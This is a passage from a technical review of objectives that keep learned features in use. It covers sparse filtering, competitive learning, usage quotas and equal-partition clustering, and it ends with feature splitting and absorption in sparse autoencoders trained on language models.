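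Zennaro and Chen's explanation is that the features are too simple to produce arbitrary codes. Scaling an input $x$ by $c$ multiplies every response $|w_j\cdot x|$ by $|c|$. With the weights and row lengths fixed after training, example normalisation cancels this factor, so $x$, $2x$ and $-x$ all receive the same code. They also prove that inputs separated by a small angle receive similar codes, but inputs that point in very different directions may receive similar codes too.

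This result requires the absolute value. Suppose two features respond to one input with 0.001 and −1, and to a nearly identical input with −0.001 and −1, and feature normalisation scales both features equally. With the absolute value, the two inputs have the same code. With a ReLU that has a small positive floor, the first input's responses are 0.001 and the floor value, so its code is close to $(1,0)$. Both responses to the second input are at the floor, so its code is $(0.71, 0.71)$. In a test with nine points in three narrow angular groups, Zennaro and Chen found that the absolute value kept the groups together, while the ReLU and sigmoid versions gave opposite codes to some points from the same group.

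The strength of this restriction depends on the amount of data. If there are no more examples than input dimensions and the examples are linearly independent, weights can be chosen to produce any activation matrix. But Ngiam and colleagues trained on 200,000 patches of natural images with 256 pixels each. Each feature's 256 weights had to determine 200,000 responses, so patches whose pixel vectors pointed in similar directions could not receive unrelated codes. The learned features were edge detectors much like those from reconstruction methods. Ngiam and colleagues also suggest using the objective with deeper networks, which can produce more varied codes from the same inputs and would presumably weaken the restriction.

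Preserving angles helps only when angles carry the relevant information. Zennaro and Chen generated three groups of points around $(1,1)$, $(2,-1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. Sparse filtering gave the first and third groups the same code because they lie on one line through the origin, while a soft version of k-means separated them.

They found a similar contrast in recordings of ten German actors expressing seven emotions. In nearest-neighbour tests, ordinary distance predicted the emotion better than angle did, while angle predicted the speaker better. When the new code had at most 15 dimensions, a Gaussian mixture, which relies on ordinary distance, gave better features than sparse filtering for recognising emotions. Sparse filtering gave better features for recognising speakers at every size they tried. The recordings and the objective were the same in both cases, so the quality of the features depended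 on whether the task was to recognise emotions or speakers. Zennaro and Chen (2016), in *On the Use of Sparse Filtering for Covariate Shift Adaptation*, prove a related result: when the distribution of the data changes between training and testing, sparse filtering can compensate for the change only if angles explain the labels.

### Lower cost, worse features

Training sparse filtering for longer can make its features worse, which suggests that its objective does not measure their quality. Lederer and Guadarrama (2015), in *Compute Less to Get More*, found that test accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaked after about 20 iterations and then fell steadily, even though the minimiser was still running on the objective. Stopping early raised accuracy from 57.7% to 62.5% with 243 features, and from 58.2% to 63.8% with 486.

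They chose the stopping point using what they call *roundness*, the mean eigenvalue of $AA^{\top}$ divided by the largest. It is 1 when the activity is equally strong in every direction of feature space. Among the four toy codes, the split code scores 1, the duplicated and dead-unit codes each score 0.5, and the constant code scores 0.25. Roundness rose and fell with test accuracy during training. As with effective rank, a decline in roundness can mean either that features have become more alike or that a few of them now account for most of the activity.

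Even with early stopping, sparse filtering did worse than features that take very little computation to build. Lederer and Guadarrama made these features by picking random patches from the training images and adjusting their contrast. The patches reached 63.7% with 243 features and 66.1% with 486, ahead of sparse filtering at both sizes. Because they come directly from the images, they reflect the structure of the data and are as diverse as the images, without any objective. This result is from one dataset, but it weakens the case that coverage is a sufficient objective. An even, sparse activation matrix may be a useful constraint on features whose content comes from another source.

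### Scale-free sparsity with a reconstruction term

In *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, Dooms and Gauderis (2025) use the same mathematics but keep the reconstruction error. Each latent in their autoencoders multiplies two linear functions of the input, $(l_j\cdot x)(r_j\cdot x)$, and the decoder rebuilds all the pairwise products of the input's entries. They argue that an L1 penalty encourages dead latents because it penalizes the absolute size of activations, which training can reduce by shrinking them all towards zero.

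They replace it with the Hoyer density. For a vector $f$ with $n$ entries,

$$D(f) = \frac{\|f\|_1/\|f\|_2 - 1}{\sqrt{n}-1}.$$

Sparse filtering sums the ratio $\|f\|_1/\|f\|_2$ over examples. Here the ratio is rescaled to give a density that runs from 0, for a single nonzero entry, to 1, for entries of equal size. Random Gaussian entries score about 0.8. Dividing all activations by ten lowers L1 by 90% but leaves the density unchanged, so uniformly shrinking a latent's activations does not reduce the penalty.

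Sparse filtering applies the ratio to columns, whereas Dooms and Gauderis apply it to rows. They compute each latent's density over all tokens in a batch and add the sum of these densities, weighted by $\alpha$, to the reconstruction error. This rewards lifetime sparsity directly. In the toy codes, a split feature has density 0, a cat feature 0.41 and a constant feature 1. The penalty alone would therefore favour latents that respond to a single token, but the reconstruction error discourages them because they explain little of the data.

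A penalty applied to each row separately does not compare latents with each other. An exact copy of a latent has the same density as the original, so any pressure to separate them must come from the rest of the loss. The density removes one cause of dead latents, the pressure to shrink, but it does not bring a silent latent back into use. It is undefined for a row of zeros, and for a nearly silent row it depends only on the pattern of the remaining activity.

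Dooms and Gauderis trained these autoencoders on a layer of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, with 16,384 latents. Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.1 reduced the average density from 0.6 to 0.2 without increasing the reconstruction error, but stronger penalties did increase it. At $\alpha = 1$, about 2% of latents still responded densely. In a version trained to order its latents by importance, the dense ones came first, which suggests that the reconstruction relied on them. Forcing all latents to respond equally rarely would have removed some of the most useful ones.

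## How else can every feature be kept in use, and what if the data are uneven?

Sparse filtering keeps features in use by rescaling their responses. Other methods adjust how units compete, and they date back to early networks in which only one unit in a group responded to each example.

### Units that never win

In *Competitive Learning* (1986), Rumelhart and Zipser studied groups of units in which the unit with the largest input wins each example and the others stay silent. Each unit has a total weight of 1 to spread over its input lines. If $n$ lines are active in an example, the winner changes its weight on line $i$ by

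$$\Delta w_i = g\left(\frac{c_i}{n} - w_i\right),$$

where $c_i$ is 1 for an active line and 0 otherwise, and $g$ is the learning rate. The winner's weights therefore move towards the example, while the losers' weights do not change.

Units sometimes share the examples evenly under this rule. In one experiment, two units learned from 24 patterns, each made of two neighbouring points on a 4 by 4 grid, and each unit came to respond to about half of the grid. Rumelhart and Zipser attribute this to the overlap between neighbouring patterns. If the units win $N_1$ and $N_2$ patterns, and $B$ patterns lie on each side of the border between them, the most stable division minimises $B(1/N_1 + 1/N_2)$. For a fixed $B$, this quantity is $0.167B$ when the patterns are divided 12 and 12, compared with $0.222B$ for 6 and 18.

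This balance depends on the data. When the patterns were letters on a grid of 7 by 14 points, many points never became active. A unit that started with most of its weight on those points could lose every time and never improve, because only winners learn. Frank Rosenblatt, the inventor of the perceptron, had encountered a more extreme version of the problem decades earlier. His network sorted patterns into two sets without labels, but the set with an early majority received most of the reinforcement and eventually included every pattern. He solved this by shrinking all the weights by a fixed fraction before each increase, which made an equal division stable.

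Rumelhart and Zipser tried two ways to keep every unit in use. In *leaky learning*, losing units also move towards the example, but at about a tenth of the winner's rate. The other method gives each unit a threshold that falls when the unit loses and rises when it wins. Both worked about equally well in their experiments, although they warn that changing thresholds may distort the competition.

The leaky learning formula also implies that a unit that always loses moves, on average, towards the mean of all the examples. Two such units therefore move towards the same point and may become near copies before either wins.

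DeSieno (1988), in *Adding a Conscience to Competitive Learning*, gave frequent winners a handicap. Each of $F$ units keeps a running estimate $p_j$ of how often it wins, and the winner is the unit with the smallest value of

$$\|x - w_j\|^2 - C\left(\frac{1}{F} - p_j\right).$$

Suppose there are four units and $C$ is 10. A unit that wins 40% of the examples has 1.5 added to its squared distance, while a unit that never wins has 2.5 subtracted. The idle unit therefore beats the frequent winner on any example where its squared distance is larger by less than 4. This adjustment affects only the choice of winner, and the winner then learns in the usual way.

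None of these remedies stops separate groups of units from learning the same thing. Rumelhart and Zipser trained groups of two units on the letter pairs AA, AB, BA and BB. In some runs the two units divided the pairs by their first letter, and in others by their second. Two groups trained together could both settle on the first letter. Every unit would then be in use, but none would record the second letter. Rumelhart and Zipser noted that groups could "repel" one another to prevent this, but did not pursue the idea. When they used a single group of four units, each unit learned one whole pair, so the number of units in a group determined whether the network detected single letters or pairs.

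### Inhibition against copies, thresholds against silence

Földiák (1990), in *Forming Sparse Representations by Local Anti-Hebbian Learning*, combined a rule against copies with a separate rule against uneven use. His units are on or off, and several can be on at once. Each unit learns its input weights by a form of Hebb's rule. Units $i$ and $j$ also share an inhibitory connection $w_{ij} \leq 0$, and each unit has a threshold $t_i$. With $p$ as the target rate of firing, the two further rules are

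$$\Delta w_{ij} = -\alpha\,(y_i y_j - p^2), \qquad \Delta t_i = \gamma\,(y_i - p).$$

If two units fire independently at rate $p$, they fire together on a fraction $p^2$ of the examples, and the connection between them does not change on average. If they fire together more often, the inhibition between them grows. The threshold rule works like the conscience, lowering a silent unit's threshold by $\gamma p$ on every example until the unit begins to fire.

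For the earlier photographs of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors, these rules distinguish two codes that sparse filtering scores equally. With $p = 0.5$, two identical cat features are on together in half of the examples, twice the permitted quarter, so the inhibition between them grows. Features for "cat" and "indoors" are on together in exactly a quarter of the examples, so their connection stays the same. Having each copy respond to only one cat photograph would break the threshold rule, which makes every unit fire on half of the examples. One way to satisfy both rules is for a copy to become an "indoors" feature.

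With $p = 0.25$, however, the split code satisfies both rules, because each of its features fires on a quarter of the examples and no two fire together. The target rate thus helps determine whether the system learns general or narrow features, as the number of features does in sparse filtering.

Földiák tested the network on images of 8 by 8 points in which each of the 16 possible horizontal and vertical lines appeared with probability 1/8. With 16 units and a target rate of 1/8, each unit learned a different line. These conditions are ideal because all the features are equally common and the target matches their frequency. If one line appeared in only 1% of images, its unit's threshold would keep falling until the unit fired on about 12% of all images, mostly in response to something other than that line.

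Neuroscientists call this kind of self-adjustment *homeostasis*, and Perrinet (2010) studied its effect in *Role of Homeostasis in Learning Sparse Representations*. His system rebuilds an image patch by repeatedly choosing the feature that best matches what remains unexplained. Features chosen early improve and are then chosen more often. Perrinet corrects for this by comparing each match with that feature's own past matches, so a match of 1 that is in one feature's top 5% is chosen over a match of 3 that is average for another. Every feature then has about the same chance of being chosen. On patches of natural images, different sparse coding algorithms gave similar results, but homeostasis made the use of features more even and the code more efficient. Edges of different orientations and positions are all fairly common in such patches, so these data do not show what happens when some features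 are rare.

### A target for average activity

Early sparse autoencoders used a gentler form of the same idea, which Andrew Ng's 2011 course notes helped to popularise. Their hidden units have sigmoid outputs between 0 and 1. If $\hat\rho_j$ is the average output of unit $j$ over the data and $\rho$ is the target, the objective includes the penalty

$$\sum_j \mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\hat\rho_j) = \sum_j \left[\rho\ln\frac{\rho}{\hat\rho_j} + (1-\rho)\ln\frac{1-\rho}{1-\hat\rho_j}\right].$$

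Each term is zero when the average equals the target and grows without limit as the average approaches 0 or 1. Its values on the toy codes depend strongly on the target:

| Target | Split | Duplicated | Two dead | Constant | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\rho = 0.5$ | 0.58 | 0 | infinite | infinite | 0 |
| $\rho = 0.25$ | 0 | 0.52 | infinite | infinite | 0.52 |

The penalty is high for dead and constant units under either target. But it is computed for each unit separately, so it cannot distinguish copied units from distinct ones. At $\rho = 0.5$, the duplicated code and the attribute code both score perfectly. At $\rho = 0.25$, they score equally badly, and the split code scores better.

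A unit's average activity also doesn't show how its activity varies across examples. A unit that outputs 0.05 on every example meets a 5% target exactly, but its output can't distinguish one example from another. In practice, the reconstruction error discourages such units because they contribute only a constant.

*Winner-Take-All Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2014) reports that this penalty works only for certain targets and that a suitable weight is often hard to find. The penalty is also hard to apply to ReLU units, because their average activation can exceed 1, where the formula is undefined.

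### A quota in every batch

Makhzani and Frey replace the penalty with a direct rule. During training, each hidden unit keeps only its largest few per cent of activations across a batch of examples and sets the rest to zero. The decoder rebuilds the examples from the remaining activations, and the error signal reaches the encoder only through those. After training, they switch the rule off and use the ordinary ReLU outputs as features.

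The winner-take-all rule resembles TopK applied to the rows of the activation matrix instead of its columns. TopK may never select some units, whereas this rule gives every unit the same quota. With a quota of 5% and a batch of 100, each unit learns from five examples. Makhzani and Frey consider this regular learning crucial for avoiding dead units. However, a ReLU unit that outputs zero on the whole batch still receives no error signal, because it has no positive activations to keep.

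In a test on handwritten digits, a linear classifier had an error rate of 1.20% using features from 2,000 units trained with a quota of 5%, compared with 1.35% using features from a k-sparse autoencoder, which uses the TopK rule. The best quota is a compromise, because high quotas produced small, local features and very low ones produced features that resembled whole digits instead of parts.

Units could all be in use and still repeat one another. On photographs of faces, 256 units with a 5% quota included separate features for the same mouths, noses and glasses in different positions. On small colour photographs, several units learned the same horizontal edge at different heights. These units duplicate one another's content but fire on different images. Makhzani and Frey removed most of this redundancy by switching to a *convolutional* network, which applies each feature at every position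 in the image and so does not need a new unit for each position.

Convolution alone didn't prevent redundant features. A convolutional autoencoder with 16 features, trained with dropout on photographs of house numbers, learned 16 copies of the input image because dropout rewards copies. To prevent this, Makhzani and Frey kept only each feature's strongest response in each image, then applied the batch quota to those responses.

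A fixed quota works poorly for rare features. Suppose a pattern appears in one image in a thousand. A batch of 100 images contains it 0.1 times on average, but the quota assigns five images in every batch to the pattern's unit. Nearly all the images used to train the unit will therefore lack the pattern.

### A minimum share

Requiring a minimum level of use is less demanding than setting a quota. *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas, 2023) uses such a minimum to find concepts inside trained image classifiers. The data are the classifier's activation vectors at different positions in an image. The method learns a set of perpendicular directions, each with a threshold, and treats each direction as a detector whose output $y$ lies between 0 and 1.

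One part of the objective rewards positions that activate only a few detectors, and another makes the strongest detectors confident. A single detector that claimed every position could satisfy both. The *inactive classifier loss* prevents this. For $F$ detectors it is

$$L_{\text{ic}} = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{j=1}^{F}\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{\bar u_j}{\nu}\right), \qquad \nu = \frac{\tau}{F},$$

where $\bar u_j$ is the average of $y_j^{2.5}$ over all positions. The exponent reduces the credit for unsure responses, so an output of 0.9 counts as 0.77 and an output of 0.5 as only 0.18. The setting $\tau$ gives the floor as a fraction of an equal share. With 512 detectors and $\tau = 0.7$, an equal share is 0.195% of the positions and the floor is 0.137%. A detector at half the floor has a penalty of 0.5, and one above the floor has none, however active it is.

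With the same $\tau$, the four toy codes score 0, 0, 0.5 and 0, so the floor penalises only the code with dead units. It does not penalise copies or features that are always on, so other parts of the method have to deal with those.

Doumanoglou and colleagues measured the effect by comparing the detectors with labelled image regions. Each detector gets the label it matches best and a score for the overlap. One measure adds the scores of all detectors, and the other adds only the best score for each distinct label. For example, three detectors that all match "sky" with a score of 0.3 contribute 0.9 to the first measure and 0.3 to the second.

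In both classifiers, ResNet18 and VGG16, the total was well below that of the network's original neurons without the floor and well above it with the floor. The distinct-label measure improved for ResNet18 but was about the same as for the original neurons in VGG16. Keeping more detectors in use therefore produced more that matched some concept, but did not always add many more concepts.

A comparison with directions learned from labels supports the same conclusion. The unsupervised method scored higher on the total but much lower on the distinct-label measure. The supervised method had an advantage on that measure because it had 660 directions instead of 512, each with a different label. But Doumanoglou and colleagues also attribute the gap to several unsupervised detectors sharing one concept. Those detectors cannot have the same direction, because the method forces all directions to be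 perpendicular. The sparsity term also encourages them to respond to different positions, so their behaviour is closer to splitting the concept than to duplicating it.

A later paper by Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025), drops the requirement that directions be perpendicular and adds a ceiling on each detector's average use. If a detector's average use $\bar u_j$ exceeds the ceiling $r$, its penalty is $(\bar u_j - r)/(1-r)$. The training procedure treats the floor and the ceiling as constraints, each with a small tolerance, instead of adding them to the main objective with fixed weights. Between the two limits, a detector can be used as much or as little as the data require.

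The combined method recovered all three concepts in a synthetic test, but each concept was present at exactly one third of the positions. The test therefore doesn't show whether the limits work when concepts occur at uneven rates.

### Equal partition

Some self-supervised image methods go further than a floor and demand equal shares. Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019), in *Self-Labelling via Simultaneous Clustering and Representation Learning*, alternate between two steps. They assign every image to one of $K$ groups of equal size, and then train a network to predict the assignments. SwAV, a later method, assigns images in each batch and trains the network to predict the assignment of one view of a photograph from another view. Assran, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning*, write SwAV's requirement as two conditions on the matrix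 of assignments $P$:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} P_{ki} = \frac{N}{K}\ \text{ for every group } k, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} P_{ki} = 1\ \text{ for every image } i .$$

An image can belong partly to several groups, but its shares add up to 1, and every group receives the same total.

SwAV meets these conditions with the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm. The algorithm starts from a matrix of positive scores, scales each row to sum to the required total, then scales each column to sum to 1, and repeats. Column scaling changes the row totals, but by less each time.

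In the earlier example with two cats and two dogs, output 1 had scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, and output 2 had scores of 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The scores add up to 2.9 for output 1 and 1.2 for output 2, but each total should be 2. After repeated scaling, output 1 has shares of 0.64 and 0.61 in the cats and 0.37 in each dog, and output 2 has the rest. Raising the scores to the fourth power before scaling makes the assignment sharper, with shares of 0.91, 0.86, 0.11 and 0.11 for output 1. The result does not depend on the order of the photographs, unlike the result of the inhibition rule that Romero and colleagues used.

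A similar problem arises in mixture-of-experts language models, which send each token to a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. If the router favours some experts early, those experts improve and attract more tokens. The Switch Transformer (2021) discourages this with a penalty proportional to $F\sum_j f_j P_j$, where $F$ is the number of experts, $f_j$ is the share of tokens sent to expert $j$, and $P_j$ is its average routing probability. With four experts, this expression equals 1 when use is even and 4 when one expert receives everything. DeepSeek-V3 (2024) relies mainly on an adjustable bias that raises the routing scores of underused experts and lowers those of overused ones, much like DeSieno's conscience. Even use also avoids wasting hardware on idle experts.

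### Groups of unequal size

The main objection to all these methods is that real features are not equally common. Suppose 100 inputs form four natural groups of 40, 20, 20 and 20, and each input activates one feature. With equal quotas, each of four features must respond to 25 inputs. The feature for the large group can respond to only 25 of its 40 inputs, so the other 15 are split among the other three features. Each of those then responds to its own group's 20 inputs and 5 unrelated ones.

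Five features with quotas of 20 avoid this mixing, but they divide the large group between two features. Both features are fully used and neither is a copy of the other, but the division may not reflect anything important in the data. Equal quotas match the natural groups here only if the number of features is right and the groups are equal in size.

A soft preference for even use is less rigid. The information objective of Bridle and colleagues gives the natural grouping 1.33 and four equal groups 1.39, so the pressure to move those 15 inputs is small. Other terms can outweigh it, such as the requirement that two views of an image receive the same code. But the objective still favours the wrong grouping, and does so more strongly as the natural groups become more uneven.

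A method can have this bias without explicit quotas. For example, k-means minimises the total squared distance between examples and the nearest of $K$ central points. Suppose there are three groups of 400, 20 and 20 examples, each with a Gaussian spread of 1 in every direction. Three central points could represent one group each, or two could divide the large group while the small groups share the third. Dividing the large group reduces the total by about 255, while merging the small groups increases it by $10D^2$, where $D$ is the distance between their centres. The second arrangement therefore gives a lower total whenever $D$ is below about 5, even though groups 5 apart barely overlap. If all three groups had 20 examples, the limit would be about 1.1.

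Assran and colleagues show that several self-supervised methods are variants of k-means and so share its bias toward groups of roughly equal size. SwAV explicitly requires equal sizes. MSN rewards agreement between two views and adds the entropy of average use, which Bridle and colleagues called fairness. VICReg has no groups, but when its invariance term dominates, its loss reduces to that of k-means with an additional term that keeps the central points perpendicular. The objection therefore applies to some decorrelation methods as well as to coverage terms.

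### Tests on imbalanced images

Assran and colleagues tested this sensitivity by changing which images they grouped into training batches while keeping the dataset the same. Each balanced batch contained equal numbers of images from 960 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Each imbalanced batch contained images from only 8 categories for SimCLR and 2 for VICReg and MSN. Every image had the same overall chance of selection in both conditions. The researchers used the category labels only to build the batches.

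The table shows how many points each method lost or gained when trained on the imbalanced batches. The tasks are classifying images in ImageNet, classifying species in iNaturalist, and judging distance in computer-generated scenes.

| Method | ImageNet | iNaturalist | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | −11.2 | −8.0 | +0.9 |
| MSN | −17.7 | −15.1 | +1.9 |
| VICReg | −17.7 | −17.3 | +0.7 |
| data2vec | −0.8 | +0.3 | −1.5 |
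| MAE | −0.1 | +1.4 | 0.0 |

The three methods that spread features over a batch became much less accurate at classification. MAE, which rebuilds missing parts of an image, and data2vec, which doesn't compute statistics over a batch, hardly changed. This is probably because features for ImageNet categories can't spread a batch evenly over many groups when it contains only two categories, while features that vary within a category can. Images generated to show what MSN's outputs represented fit this explanation, because they shared shapes, poses or textures after imbalanced training and recognisable categories after balanced training.

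This experiment tests narrow batches more than uneven data. Each batch contained two equally common categories and none of the other 998. A real dataset with a few common and many rare categories is less extreme, and a method that balances feature use over the whole dataset would not face the same constraint in every batch.

Assran and colleagues tested a milder imbalance by placing a handwritten digit in the corner of each CIFAR-10 photograph. The digits followed a power law, with the $k$-th most common appearing in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$, so the most common digit was on about 20% of the images and the rarest on about 6%. They trained one network with a uniform target for average use and another with a target that matched the digit frequencies. In the examples they display, an image's nearest neighbours showed the same digit under the matching target but different digits under the uniform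 one. The network with the uniform target had apparently discarded the digit and relied on the photographs, whose categories were equally common.

### Targets that follow the data

The matching target in that experiment is one reply to the objection. Assran and colleagues change MSN by replacing the reward for entropy with a penalty on the distance between average use $\bar p$ and a chosen distribution $\pi$:

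$$\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,\pi) = \lambda\sum_k \bar p_k \ln\frac{\bar p_k}{\pi_k}.$$

A uniform $\pi$ recovers the original method. For the four groups above, $\pi = (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2)$ would remove the pressure to split the large group. Feature Choice SAEs similarly apply a power-law target to latents.

This version was trained on iNaturalist, which has about 430,000 images of 8,142 species, some far more common than others. It identified the species with 29.1% accuracy when the target was uniform and 32.1% when the target matched the true frequencies of the species. Those frequencies are normally unknown, so the experiments also included a mild power law, $\pi_k \propto k^{-0.25}$, in which the largest share is 5.6 times the 1,000th largest. Accuracy with this target was 30.1%. Results on five other tasks improved by 0.9 to 2.7 points with the true frequencies and by 0 to 2.1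 points with the power law.

The same power law gave worse results for networks trained on ImageNet, where the categories are about equally common. With a uniform target, these networks reached 41.9% on iNaturalist's species and 81.7% on the hundred categories of CIFAR-100. With the power law, they reached 22.0% and 63.8%. Likewise, if the real groups in the toy example had 25 inputs each, quotas of 40, 20, 20 and 20 would put 15 inputs in the wrong group.

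Performance dropped by up to 20 points with an uneven target on even data, and by about 3 with a uniform target on uneven data. The comparison is not exact because the ImageNet networks were larger, but an uneven target still looks like a risky default when the frequencies are unknown. Assran and colleagues claim only to demonstrate the problem, not to solve it.

A floor needs less information, since it only has to be lower than the share of the rarest feature that matters. In the example with four groups, an equal share is 25 inputs, and the small groups have 20 each. A floor at 70% of an equal share (17.5 inputs) therefore permits the natural grouping, while a floor at 90% (22.5 inputs) rules it out.

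Long-tailed data require a much lower floor. Suppose 512 features never occur together, and the $k$-th most common appears with frequency proportional to $1/k$. The rarest then has about 15% of an equal share. Doumanoglou and colleagues set the floor at 70% in most of their experiments. About 400 of the 512 features would be too rare to meet it.

Their own results don't support low floors, however. They tried floors of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and found little difference for ResNet18 but higher total scores with higher floors for VGG16. They also tried different floors for different detectors, with the highest four times the lowest, and the results barely changed. The total can rise when several detectors share a common concept, so a higher total does not show that higher floors preserved rare concepts.

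Low floors also do not prevent splitting when there are more features than groups. With five features and four groups, an equal share is 20 inputs, and a floor of 70% of that share is 14. The fifth feature can meet the floor by taking 14 of the large group's 40 inputs, which leaves 26 for the original feature. Any target that gives the fifth feature a positive share has a similar effect if each input activates only one feature. If inputs can activate several features, as in Földiák's network, the fifth feature can instead respond to an attribute that several groups share.

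## How does feature splitting in sparse autoencoders differ from duplication?

When five features have to share four groups, two of them may divide the largest group. SAEs do something similar on a much larger scale. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting after they compared SAEs of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents trained on the same layer of a small language model. The base64 latent described earlier split into three in the 4,096-latent SAE, for letters, digits and encoded text, and into many more in the largest.

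The three latents in the middle SAE make real distinctions. The letter and digit latents raise the probability of mostly the same next tokens, but the digit latent favours further digits far less. This fits the model's tokenizer, which joins neighbouring digits into one token, so another digit never follows a single-digit token. The latent for encoded text responds strongly to "ICAgICAg", which encodes six spaces.

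Latents for common words split in the same way. The 512-latent SAE had a latent for "the" in mathematical prose, which made words like "denominator" and "theorem" more likely. In the 16,384-latent SAE, one latent for "the" in writing about machine learning made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, and another for abstract algebra did the same for "quotient" and "subgroup". One SAE had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the" in different contexts. Some latents in the larger SAEs combined parts of several latents from a smaller one, so the latents did not form a neat tree.

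### Telling a split from a copy

Suppose an SAE has two latents for base64. If they are copies that split the activation equally, we can delete one and double the other without changing the reconstruction. If one fires on letters and the other on digits, deleting the digit latent leaves the digits without a base64 latent. Rescaling the letter latent doesn't help, because it doesn't fire on digits.

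Decoder directions are a poor guide to whether latents are split or duplicated. Bricken and colleagues found that split latents also point in similar directions, presumably because they have similar effects on the model's predictions. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) test how latents respond instead. They train a linear classifier to recognise tokens that start with a given letter, using only the $k$ most useful latents. They score it by F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found. If adding one more latent raises F1 by more than 0.03, they count that latent as part of a split.

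In one SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B, one latent responded to words starting with a lowercase "l" and another to words starting with a capital "L". Using both raised F1 by about 0.08. A duplicate of either latent would have added almost nothing, since it would fire on the same tokens. Chanin and colleagues do not consider this kind of split a problem, because both parts are easy to identify and some tasks need the finer distinction.

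A split may pass this test even if the distinction doesn't matter to the network. The article and possessive latents that Zhang and Wang studied would probably pass, because they fire on different words, yet they had nearly the same effects on the model's output. A split is clearly informative when its latents differ both in what they respond to and in how they affect the output, as the base64 latents do.

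### An objective with no natural stopping point

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealised set of features, and that smaller dictionaries summarise that set. If so, splitting would stop once every idealised feature had its own latent, but nothing in the usual SAE objective would make splitting stop there.

To see why, imagine an SAE with one latent for every distinct training input. The latent for input $x_i$ has decoder direction $x_i/\|x_i\|$, fires with strength $\|x_i\|$ on that input, and is silent on all the others. The reconstruction is perfect and L0 is 1, the lowest value possible for a nonzero input. L1 is also as low as it can be. With decoder directions of length one and no decoder bias, any exact reconstruction $x = \sum_j f_j d_j$ satisfies

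$$\|x\| = \Big\|\sum_j f_j d_j\Big\| \ \leq\ \sum_j f_j ,$$

and the one-latent-per-input dictionary reaches this limit on every input. No dictionary of meaningful features can beat it, yet it is only a list of the data.

An ordinary encoder can implement this solution in some cases. If all inputs have length $r$ and no two have a cosine similarity above $\rho$, the latents can be

$$f_i(x) = \frac{r}{1-\rho}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(x,x_i)-\rho\big).$$

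When all inputs have the same length, the cosine is a linear function of $x$, so this is a standard ReLU encoder. When lengths vary, one linear threshold may not be able to separate an input that lies in the middle of the others.

Measures of redundancy would not flag this dictionary either, because it has no dead latents, no two latents fire together, and every latent fires equally often. Requiring equal use even encourages such a dictionary. Suppose an SAE has 16,384 latents, of which 40 fire on each token. If all fire equally often, each fires on 0.24% of tokens, so covering a concept that appears on 1% of tokens takes at least four latents. With 131,072 latents, each fires on 0.03% of tokens, and covering the same concept takes more than thirty.

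Real SAEs are nowhere near this limit. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion data points, about 61,000 for each latent in their largest SAE, so latents had to generalise. The argument shows only that the objective favours more splitting as width grows. In practice, splitting stops because there are too few latents.

An SAE can keep recombining even perfectly distinct features into new latents. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can learn one for each colour and one for each shape, so two fire on a blue square. An SAE with nine latents can learn one for each combination, so only one fires. The wider SAE is sparser and reconstructs just as well, but it has no latent for "blue".

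### Absorption

Feature absorption, as in the earlier example of a cat latent that misses Siamese cats, is more damaging than an ordinary split. Chanin and colleagues found a clear case in an SAE with about 16,000 latents on layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. One latent seemed to detect tokens that start with "S", with an F1 of 0.81. It did not fire on the token "short", even though the model can spell that word. A latent that responds to variants of "short" fired instead.

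The "short" latent also supplied the information about the first letter. Chanin and colleagues had trained a linear classifier, or probe, to find the direction that represents "starts with S". The "short" latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly as the main latent, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Switching it off greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. Switching it off had no significant effect when Chanin and colleagues first removed the "starts with S" component from its direction.

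The sparsity penalty explains why training favours this arrangement. Let $w_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $w_2$ a perpendicular direction for "short", which never appears without $w_1$. Let $p_{10}$ be the probability that $w_1$ appears alone and $p_{11}$ the probability that both appear. Chanin and colleagues consider a family of SAEs in which $\delta$ sets the degree of absorption:

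$$f_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((w_1-\delta w_2)\cdot x\big),\quad d_1 = w_1, \qquad f_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_2\cdot x),\quad d_2 = w_2+\delta w_1 .$$

On an input $w_1 + w_2$, the general latent fires at $1-\delta$ and the specific one at 1. The reconstruction is $(1-\delta)w_1 + w_2 + \delta w_1 = w_1 + w_2$, which is exact for every $\delta$. The expected L1 penalty is

$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10},$$

so it falls steadily as absorption increases. With $p_{10}=0.20$ and $p_{11}=0.05$, it drops from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption.

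In this proof $d_2$ grows longer as $\delta$ increases, which many SAEs do not allow. If $d_2$ must have length one, $f_2$ has to rise to $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. The total activation on $w_1+w_2$ is then $1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which falls from 2 to 1.41 as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1. Absorption therefore still reduces the total activation, but by less than when $d_2$ can grow.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the prediction by training small SAEs on four known features. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature appeared only in the presence of another, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific latent. Absorption was partial when this dependence was looser. For example, when the specific feature appeared with the general one only 95% of the time, the general latent still fired on inputs that contained both, but at 0.67 instead of 1. A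 batch version of TopK, which has no L1 penalty, also produced absorption, because another latent can fire in place of a general latent that doesn't.

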